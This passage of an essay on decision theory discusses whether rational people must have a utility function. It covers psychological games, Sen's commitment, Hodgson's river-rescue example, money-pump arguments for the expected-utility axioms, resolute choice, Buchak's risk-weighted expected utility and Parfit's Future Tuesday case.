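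Some feelings depend on what a person thinks someone else expects. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which payoffs depend on people's beliefs as well as their actions. Suppose a taxi passenger feels $2 worth of guilt for every dollar by which her tip falls short of what she thinks the driver expects. If she thinks he expects $5 and gives him $2, she loses $2 in money and $6 in guilt, so she does better to give him $5. If she thinks he expects nothing, she gives nothing. Her best choice depends on what she thinks he expects, even though the options and the money each involves stay the same.

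In an equilibrium, everyone's beliefs must be correct. Passengers will tip $5 if they know drivers expect $5, and $1 if they know drivers expect $1. The theory can therefore explain how different customs persist among people with the same feelings, but it can't predict which custom a town will have.

Geanakoplos and colleagues' simplest example is harder to reconcile with the axioms. A woman sends a friend either flowers or chocolates. He likes both equally, and she enjoys surprising him. If she always sends the same gift, he will come to expect it. If she tosses a coin each time, she surprises him half the time, so she prefers tossing the coin to sending either gift for certain. The independence axiom implies that if she is indifferent between two options, a coin toss between them should be no better than either. Her preference is sensible, but it violates this axiom.

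She does have a fixed utility function if we describe the outcomes as "flowers he expected", "flowers he didn't expect", and so on. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires her to rank every lottery over these outcomes, including one that always produces flowers he didn't expect. That lottery is impossible if her friend learns from experience, because he would come to expect flowers she sent regularly. An outcome here depends on its own probability, rather than on the other option as it did for the woman who regretted refusing a sure prize. The theorist therefore can't vary outcomes and probabilities separately to measure the gift-giver's utilities.

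In 2009, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg extended the theory to beliefs that change during a game. For instance, a man who lends a colleague $100 without asking for a receipt shows that he expects her to repay it. She may therefore feel worse about keeping this money than about keeping $100 that he dropped in the corridor, even though each of them would end up with the same amount of money in either case.

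### The two apples

Guilt towards a trusting colleague still affects how the borrower feels, but Amartya Sen argued in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that people sometimes act for others without expecting to feel better for it. If hearing about torture makes a person miserable and she acts to stop it, he called her motive *sympathy*. If it doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something about it, he called it *commitment*. In his account, commitment can lead someone to knowingly choose an action that is worse for her own welfare than another she could have taken.

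Sen told a story of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, of course. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. Sen thought this answer would be right if the first boy wanted his friend to have the large apple, but the boy's anger suggests that he wanted it himself and would have taken the small one out of politeness.

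Politeness can also produce choices that look inconsistent. In another of Sen's examples, a guest leaves the last apple in a bowl for someone else, but takes one if there are two. If the options are "an apple" and "no apple", he seems to prefer no apple in the first case and an apple in the second. The conflict disappears if we distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two. It is reasonable to care about this difference, so the new description meets Broome's condition.

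The axioms are therefore compatible with commitment, as long as a person's preferences include everything that affects her choice. Sen objected to economists using one ranking to represent what a person would choose, what she thinks is right, and what is good for her. These can all differ, as when a boy takes the smaller apple out of politeness.

### The parent in the river

Hodgson takes the objection further in *Altruism and morality*, with the example of a parent who dives into a freezing, swollen river to save a drowning child. He argues that an altruistic act, in the traditional sense, may bring a net loss to the person who does it, even counting the "warm glow" of having helped. He thinks utility theory cannot account for such an act, because someone who maximises utility never willingly accepts less of it. In his view, economists who say that helping raises the parent's utility are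 treating the parent as selfish.

This argument depends on what "utility" means. Suppose the parent's choice could lead to the following outcomes. The last two columns show how good each outcome is for the parent's own life and how highly the parent ranks it.

| | Chance if the parent dives | Chance if the parent stays on the bank | Parent's welfare | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both live | 50% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
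| Only the child lives | 20% | 0% | 0 | 70 |
| Only the parent lives | 20% | 100% | 70 | 10 |
| Both die | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The parent's expected welfare is 64 from diving and 70 from staying on the bank, so by diving the parent accepts a personal loss, as Hodgson says. But the parent's expected utility is 66 from diving and only 10 from staying, so diving also maximises expected utility. The theory rules out only a parent who, all things considered, prefers to stay on the bank but freely chooses to dive.

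Gintis gave a version of this reply when he distinguished preferences about oneself from preferences about others. The philosopher Daniel Hausman developed it in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), where he defined a preference as an overall comparison that includes everything the person thinks relevant, including duty. On this definition, a parent who maximises "her own utility" need not be selfish, because her preferences can be about other people.

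Economists sometimes slip back into treating utility as pleasure. Wälde (2016), in *Emotion Research in Economics*, quotes Hal Varian's warning in a standard textbook against giving the utility function "any psychological interpretation". Yet Wälde finds it natural to think that someone who prefers a papaya to a chocolate bar enjoys the papaya more.

Hodgson also objects that the parent doesn't consult a ranking, because urgent emotions make the parent dive and the reasons come later. At most, this counts against the mentalist reading, since a parent who had time to think might choose the same thing. If the dive was closer to a reflex, it may not have been a choice, and would then be poor evidence about preferences or altruism.

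### What a preference leaves unexplained

Hausman's definition protects the theory by leaving motives out. A parent who loves the child, one who couldn't bear the guilt of standing by, and one who fears the neighbours' contempt may all rank the four outcomes the same way. "She preferred to dive" is true of all three but doesn't explain why any of them did it.

Some theorists prefer to assume self-interest until the evidence rules it out. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000) calls this principle "methodological egoism" and notes that it is attractive because it is simple and doesn't require trusting people's flattering accounts of themselves. The psychologist Daniel Batson showed how to test one self-interested explanation of helping, that people help to relieve their own distress. In an experiment he published with four colleagues in 1981, participants watched a woman called Elaine apparently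 receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some had learned that she was very like them, which was meant to increase their empathy. Some could leave early, while others would have to keep watching if they didn't help.

| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from them | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed similar to them | 91% helped | 82% helped |

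People who only wanted to relieve their own distress should have left when they could. Most of those in the top row did, but most of those in the bottom row stayed to help. Each percentage comes from only 11 people, and those who stayed may have expected to feel guilty if they left, so this experiment alone can't rule out every selfish motive. Batson later tested other explanations, including guilt, and Hodgson cites his work as evidence of real altruism.

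Economists can still draw conclusions from moral feelings without settling what explains them. In *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (2007) treat guilt as a loss of utility and pride in doing right as a gain, and ask how a society should instil them. They assume that people become numb to feelings they have too often, so a society should use each feeling where people will rarely experience it. If 95 people in 100 can be deterred from stealing, guilt works better, because only five will feel it. If only five in 100 would dive into a river to save a stranger, pride works better, because guilt would burden the other 95. This fits the common practice of blaming thieves and praising rescuers, but not blaming people who stay on the bank.

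Motives matter more when someone changes the incentives. In a study Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, some day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The fine should have made parents more punctual if their guilt about being late had stayed the same. But they seem to have stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition on the teachers and started to treat it as a service they could buy. The centres could not have predicted the increase from earlier records of lateness, because they would have needed to know why most parents had been coming on time.

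## Whether a rational person ought to have a utility function

Many defenders of expected utility accept that people violate its axioms but argue that they ought not to. Savage took this view of his own first answer to Allais, which had violated them. But someone whose preferences violate an axiom can fairly ask what harm this does her. The usual answer is that other people could take her money and give her nothing in return.

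### A pump for circular preferences

Suppose a woman prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A. She might have these preferences if she always picks the flat that is better on more features. She is renting A, and she will pay $1 to move to any flat she prefers. A letting agent offers her C, so she pays and moves. He then offers her B in place of C, and finally A in place of B. She is back in A with $3 less, and he can begin again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

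She can avoid the loss if she knows about all three offers in advance. Accepting the second would lead her to accept the third, which would leave her in A with $3 less. She would rather stay in C, so she turns the second offer down, having paid only $1 to move to a flat she likes better.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that still works on her. The agent first offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will offer her B for nothing, and if she refuses that, C for nothing. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would in effect be choosing between B and C, so she would take B. If she refuses to pay now, she will therefore end up with B, and she prefers A even at a cost of $1. She pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

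Earlier pumps of this kind relied on the doubtful assumption that a person would go on trusting her own good sense even after making a foolish choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) criticised this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Gustafsson doesn't need it in the version above, because the choice that the person's reasoning recommends ends her dealings with the agent at once.

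Few people will ever meet such an agent. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He also assumes that she would pay at least a little for anything she strictly prefers, and that what she should choose at any point depends only on what can still happen. Much of the debate concerns this last assumption.

### Pumps for the other axioms

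The woman who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one as a lawyer has no circular preferences for anyone to exploit. But she still couldn't rank them after a small change in pay, so she could swap music for law, and then law for a music career that pays $1,000 less than the original, without going against any preference at either step. She would end up worse off than if she had stayed put. She doesn't have to make the second swap, however, so her preferences may not be to blame.

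Gustafsson has a version that does force her to pay. In the career example, she starts with the music job at full pay and knows that four offers are coming.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Music at $1,000 less | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Music at $2,000 less | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Law at full pay | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Law at $1,000 less | Music at full pay |

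At offer 4 she could reasonably accept or refuse. She should therefore accept offer 3, because refusing it might leave her with law at lower pay and can't lead to anything she prefers to law at full pay. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between music at $2,000 less and law at full pay, and again either is reasonable. So refusing offer 1 might cost her $2,000, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to music at $1,000 less. She therefore accepts offer 1 and gives up $1,000, though she could have kept her job at full pay by refusing every offer.

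Unlike the money pump for circular preferences, this argument relies on a rule of caution. She must not continue when doing so might leave her with something worse than she could have now and can't bring her anything better. Gustafsson derives this rule from other principles, including that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later. He also assumes that if a pay cut in one career would leave her still undecided, so would some pay cut in the other.

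For independence, he imagines someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Two-thirds of the tickets go through to a second round, where a coin toss decides whether the holder wins. A dealer offers to leave her alone for $100. If she refuses and her ticket goes through, the dealer will offer her $1 million for it, and she knows she would accept. So refusing would mean trading her ticket for a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that less, so she pays $100 to keep a ticket she already has.

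This counts only against someone whose preference reverses. The full axiom also rules out preferring one option to another but becoming indifferent when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both. To defend the full axiom, Gustafsson needs completeness, transitivity, and the principle that making one of a lottery's prizes worse makes the lottery worse. Anyone who rejects his argument for completeness can therefore reject this one too.

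Some violations of independence come from a lack of information. Karni and colleagues describe an urn of 90 balls, adapted from one that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Thirty balls are red, and the other 60 are yellow or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but prefer a bet on "yellow or green" to one on "red or green". In each pair, drawing a green ball gives the same result for both bets, so it shouldn't affect the preference. Karni and colleagues think a perfectly rational person might choose this way because she prefers to bet where she has better information. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that such people will also, under general conditions, give up something they could have kept and gain nothing in return.

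Continuity is the hardest axiom to defend in this way. The woman who puts survival first would pay a fixed sum, say $10, to remove any risk of death, however small. A dealer could take her $10 for removing a risk of one in a trillion. She would get almost nothing in return, but she would still get a slightly better chance of survival, which is what she cares about most. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, and concedes that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the one behind the other money pumps.

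### Holding to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when one would otherwise choose differently. The woman with circular preferences could decide at the start to stay in flat A, then refuse every offer and keep both her flat and her dollar.

Gustafsson asks how she will refuse C at the last offer, since she prefers it to A. She might act against her preference, but he considers that irrational, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about. She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan, but then she escapes by giving up her circular preferences, which he thinks she should do anyway. Or she might care about keeping to her plans, and so prefer "A, as planned" to "C, breaking my plan". Gustafsson replies that having made a plan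 is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it no longer apply.

He has a point about the last offer. If she gets that far, taking C costs her nothing and gives her a flat she prefers. Her resolve helps her earlier, because if she knows she will refuse C, she has no reason to pay the agent to go away. The briefcase owner's temper protected him in a similar way, even though acting on it would have cost him money.

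But Gustafsson judges the woman by the whole series of offers, in which she pays for something she could have kept, while allowing her, at each offer, to consider only what can still happen. A resolute person considers the whole series at every offer. Gustafsson would answer that the fault lies in her preferences, which she has throughout, and not in any one choice. Whether those preferences are a fault depends on whether a rational person could keep to the plan, which he and McClennen dispute.

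Someone with incomplete preferences needs much less resolve. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down, a rule Elliott Thornley proposes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley wrote with artificial agents in mind, but a person could follow the rule too. The woman choosing a career would refuse offer 1, knowing that she will then have to refuse music at $2,000 less. If she also refuses law at full pay, she can't accept law at lower pay, so she keeps the music job. She ends up with one of the two careers at full pay and never has to act against a preference. Thornley shows that this holds generally if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming.

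Gustafsson rejects rules like this for the same reason as before. He thinks that once law at full pay is no longer available, her having turned it down has no bearing on whether to take law at lower pay. This objection is weaker here than it was in the case of the woman with circular preferences, who had to refuse something she preferred. This woman has no preference either way and must choose somehow.

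A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post about similar rules for artificial agents, suggested a different objection, that an agent following such a rule in effect picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. If so, an observer who saw only the woman's later choices could describe her with an ordinary utility function. That may be all the defender of completeness wanted under the as-if reading, but under the mentalist reading she still has no view about which career is better.

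Some money pumps also seem to work on people who satisfy every axiom. Suppose a dealer offers a woman $1, then another, and so on without end. She can stop at any time and keep what she has, but if she never stops, she has to return it all and pay him $1. At every point, taking one more dollar and then stopping is better than stopping now. Gustafsson answers that a person with foresight won't accept every offer, because she can see that she would lose money. Wherever she stops, though, she misses a larger sum that she could have had. He concludes that missing a sure gain is not a sign of irrationality, but paying for what one could have kept for free is.

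### Starlings and the missing exploiter

Defenders of utility theory often answer evolutionary critics by arguing that natural selection would have removed creatures that let others take advantage of them. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, examines this reply using the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between three senses of rationality: the psychologist's (acting for reasons), the economist's (choosing consistently) and the biologist's (maximising fitness). A creature that always maximised fitness would trivially be maximising something. But Zilhão denies that we can learn much from this about its preferences among the options an experimenter gives it, because behaviour that serves fitness can look inconsistent when described in terms of food.

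*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) shows how much a clever opponent could take from an animal. Six starlings chose between two options that each delivered either food or nothing after ten seconds. The first delivered food 50% of the time, but the bird had no signal of the outcome while it waited. The second delivered food only 20% of the time, but a signal showed straight away whether food was coming. The starlings chose the second option 99.9% of the time. They still chose it almost every time when the researchers reduced its chance of food to 10%, although this meant missing out on about 80% of the food they could have had.

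The birds understood the signals. When they could choose between the signals, they usually picked the one for certain food over an uncertain one, and an uncertain one over the one for no food. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the birds' preference for the option with less food but an early signal makes sense in the wild, where a hunter can give up as soon as it knows its prey has escaped. If a full chase takes ten seconds, ten chases with a 20% chance of success would bring two meals in 20 seconds, or one every ten seconds, because the hunter abandons the other eight at once. Ten chases with a 50% chance and no early signal would bring five meals in 100 seconds, or one every 20 seconds.

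This calculation leaves out the time spent searching. If the hunter needs ten seconds to find each animal, the second kind of prey is better, with a meal every 40 seconds instead of every 60. The researchers assume that starlings ignore search time when they compare two options, so the preference may be a rough rule that works well when prey is plentiful. The birds' preference was steady, and the experiment does not show that they would have cyclic preferences. It does show that a disadvantageous disposition can persist as long as no one around the animal exploits it.

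Gustafsson can accept all this, because his argument concerns what would happen in a possible situation, not whether people with circular preferences are likely to do badly. It is therefore a poor explanation of how people became consistent, to the extent that they are.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that most people's caution about risk is rational, although expected utility theory forbids much of it. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains her proposal by first rewriting the formula for expected utility. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to get at least that. We then add each improvement over the next-worst outcome, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. A coin toss between utilities of 40 and 60 is worth 40 plus half of the extra 20, or 50,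 which is also the ordinary average.

Buchak changes only the weights. If we list the outcomes from worst to best, the *risk-weighted expected utility* of a gamble is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

where uᵢ is the utility of outcome i, Pᵢ is the chance of getting outcome i or better, and r is the person's *risk function*. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that she might not get count for less. A coin toss between utilities of 0 and 100 is then worth

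0 + (½)² × (100 − 0) = 25

instead of 50, so she would rather have a certain 30 than take the toss. The toss between 40 and 60 is worth 45, because less is at stake. Squaring the probabilities has a simple interpretation. She values a gamble as if someone would run it twice and give her the worse of the two results.

The numbers 0 and 100 already measure how much she values the outcomes, so her caution doesn't come from further gains mattering less to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares her risk function to a principle of fairness among the people she might turn out to be, since the function determines how much weight she gives to those who do badly. The theory also allows the choices that Allais described.

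However, a person who squares her probabilities violates independence, and a dealer can exploit this. Suppose she gets 100 units of utility if a first coin toss lands heads. If it lands tails, a second toss gives her 100 or nothing. Her overall chance of 100 is ¾, which is worth (¾)² × 100 = 56.25 to her. Before the first toss, the dealer offers to go away if she gives up 1 unit, however the coins land. If she refuses and the first toss lands tails, he will offer her a certain 30 in place of the second toss. She knows she would accept the 30, because the second toss would then be worth only (½)² × 100 = 25 to her. Refusing therefore leaves her with an even chance of 30 or 100, which is worth 30 + (½)² × 70 = 47.5. Giving up the unit leaves her with 55.25, so she gives it up.

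The same example shows that she may prefer to avoid free information. If she has to decide before the first toss whether to swap the second one for 30, she will choose not to. If she can see the first toss before deciding, she will swap when it lands tails, which she regards as a worse plan. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. Buchak's defender can say that the cautious person should judge her plan as a whole and then keep to it, but this makes the theory depend partly on resolute choice.

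Defenders of expected utility often appeal to the long run, in which good and bad luck tend to even out. This reasoning has less force for someone who faces a gamble only once, and Buchak's formula reflects the difference. If the cautious woman could commit to 100 coin tosses, each worth 0 or 100, and cared only about the total, she would value them at about 47 each, close to their average of 50. She would value a single toss much further below 50 if everything depended on it. Such caution seems reasonable for a single operation or career.

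Buchak's theory doesn't show that any particular degree of caution is reasonable. If r(p) were p¹⁰, a person would value the toss between 0 and 100 at about 0.1 and refuse almost any gamble that could end badly, yet her preferences would still fit the theory. The theory shows that caution can be consistent, and that a cautious person needn't be confused about probabilities or about what she wants. To show that her caution is sensible, we would have to say how much weight the worst outcome deserves, which the axioms don't specify.

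Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences, but they also find fault with her theory. Under Buchak's theory, the cautious woman still has definite probabilities and a utility function, which could stay the same all her life. She gives up only the rule that the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its utilities.

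### Whether reason can judge what people want

Gustafsson's reply to resolute choosers also relies on more than the axioms. He holds that a rational person would not value keeping to a plan, or avoiding a money pump, for its own sake, and he acknowledges that a purely formal theory puts no such limits on what people may want. So the argument that people should be consistent depends partly on a judgment about which desires are reasonable.

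In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. In his view, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink from a glass that she wrongly thinks contains water, or if she chooses means that won't achieve it. Many modern Humeans add that a person's preferences should be consistent.

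In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tested this view by imagining a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, that he will mind it when Tuesday comes, and that Tuesdays are not special in any other way. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, although the man has made no mistake of fact.

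A Humean might look for an inconsistency in the man's preferences. Suppose that on Monday he has an appointment for a mild operation on Wednesday, and he pays $1 to replace it with an agonising one on Tuesday. When he wakes on Tuesday, he cares about what will happen to him that day, so he pays another $1 to change back. He has spent $2 to end up with his original appointment. But the office workers in Amsterdam who ordered fruit for the following week and then wanted chocolate could lose money in the same way, and their wants were much less strange. If the clinic allows only one change, the man can't be money-pumped, but he will have the agonising operation. The fault in his preference seems to be that he ignores the agony, which an argument about lost dollars doesn't capture.

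The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Humean side in 2009. She argued that such a man is hard to imagine in detail, since we may keep picturing someone like ourselves, who would dread Tuesday as it came closer. If we do succeed in imagining him, he may seem alien rather than mistaken. Her warning about strange examples is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Most people who know that something will hurt terribly think they have a reason to avoid it, whatever day of the week it happens.

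Emotions offer a more familiar way to assess what people want. Many philosophers think an emotion can fit or fail to fit its object. Fear fits something dangerous, guilt fits a wrong that the person has done, and anger fits an offence. In 2000 Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing whether an emotion fits with whether it is good to feel it. A cruel joke may be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. If someone offered a man $1,000 to be afraid of a teacup, he would have a reason to want the fear, but the teacup would be no more dangerous.

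This helps to explain two reactions to the guilt pill. The driver who takes it after a blameless accident gets rid of guilt that doesn't fit, because she did nothing wrong. The student who refuses it keeps a feeling that would fit if she stole the book. A utility function could describe either woman, but it would not show that only the student is right to think she would deserve her guilt.

A consistent person's emotions can be badly wrong. A man with a terror of pigeons might value meeting one at −10,000, plan his walks accordingly and satisfy all four axioms. Conversely, the woman choosing between music and law may admire both lives, and both may deserve admiration, without either deserving an exact amount of it. If so, her preferences can be incomplete even though all her feelings fit their objects. Critics of the axioms need this kind of case, though it counts only against completeness.

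Humeans can accept much of what philosophers say about fitting emotions. Fear fits danger, but what counts as a danger to someone may depend on what she already cares about. A mountaineer who values the summit more than his life might reasonably fear a loose rope less than his wife does. Humeans deny that anything deserves a person's concern regardless of what she already cares about, but pain next Tuesday is a plausible counterexample.

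### Why simpler animals may be more consistent

If rationality were only a matter of consistency, some animals would rival humans in it. In 2013 the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that people break the axioms more often than simpler animals do because human minds are more complex. Zilhão describes one finding behind this argument, from a 2007 study in which Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello adapted the ultimatum game for chimpanzees. The chimpanzees proposing a division of food almost always made selfish offers, and the responders accepted almost any offer above zero, whereas people often refuse low offers.

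This is weak evidence that chimpanzees are more consistent than people. The chimpanzees came closer to maximising food, but both species may have been maximising some utility function, since people who refuse may care about the other player's share as well as their own.

Stanovich's explanation is that people notice features of a situation that a simpler creature would miss, such as whether an apple is the last one in the bowl. They also value some actions for what they symbolize, such as voting in an election they have no chance of swaying. And they judge their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. Depending on which of these two desires is stronger at the time, she may buy a packet in the morning and throw it away in the afternoon.

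An animal that wants only food, and always prefers more of it, can hardly avoid having consistent preferences. A smoker who wants to stop could make her preferences more consistent by giving up that wish, but few people would say this made her more rational. She would have removed the conflict by no longer asking whether what she wants is worth wanting.

Zilhão doubts that there is a difference between people and other animals to explain. He points out that researchers have observed inconsistent preferences in animals too, and can often make them look consistent by redefining the options or the utility function, as they can with people. He concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees do no better than human beings. The starlings that gave up most of their food support him if rationality means getting as much as possible, but not if it means having steady preferences. A fair comparison would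 have to give people and animals equally simple choices, since a thirsty mouse choosing between two amounts of water faces a much easier choice than a woman choosing between music and law.
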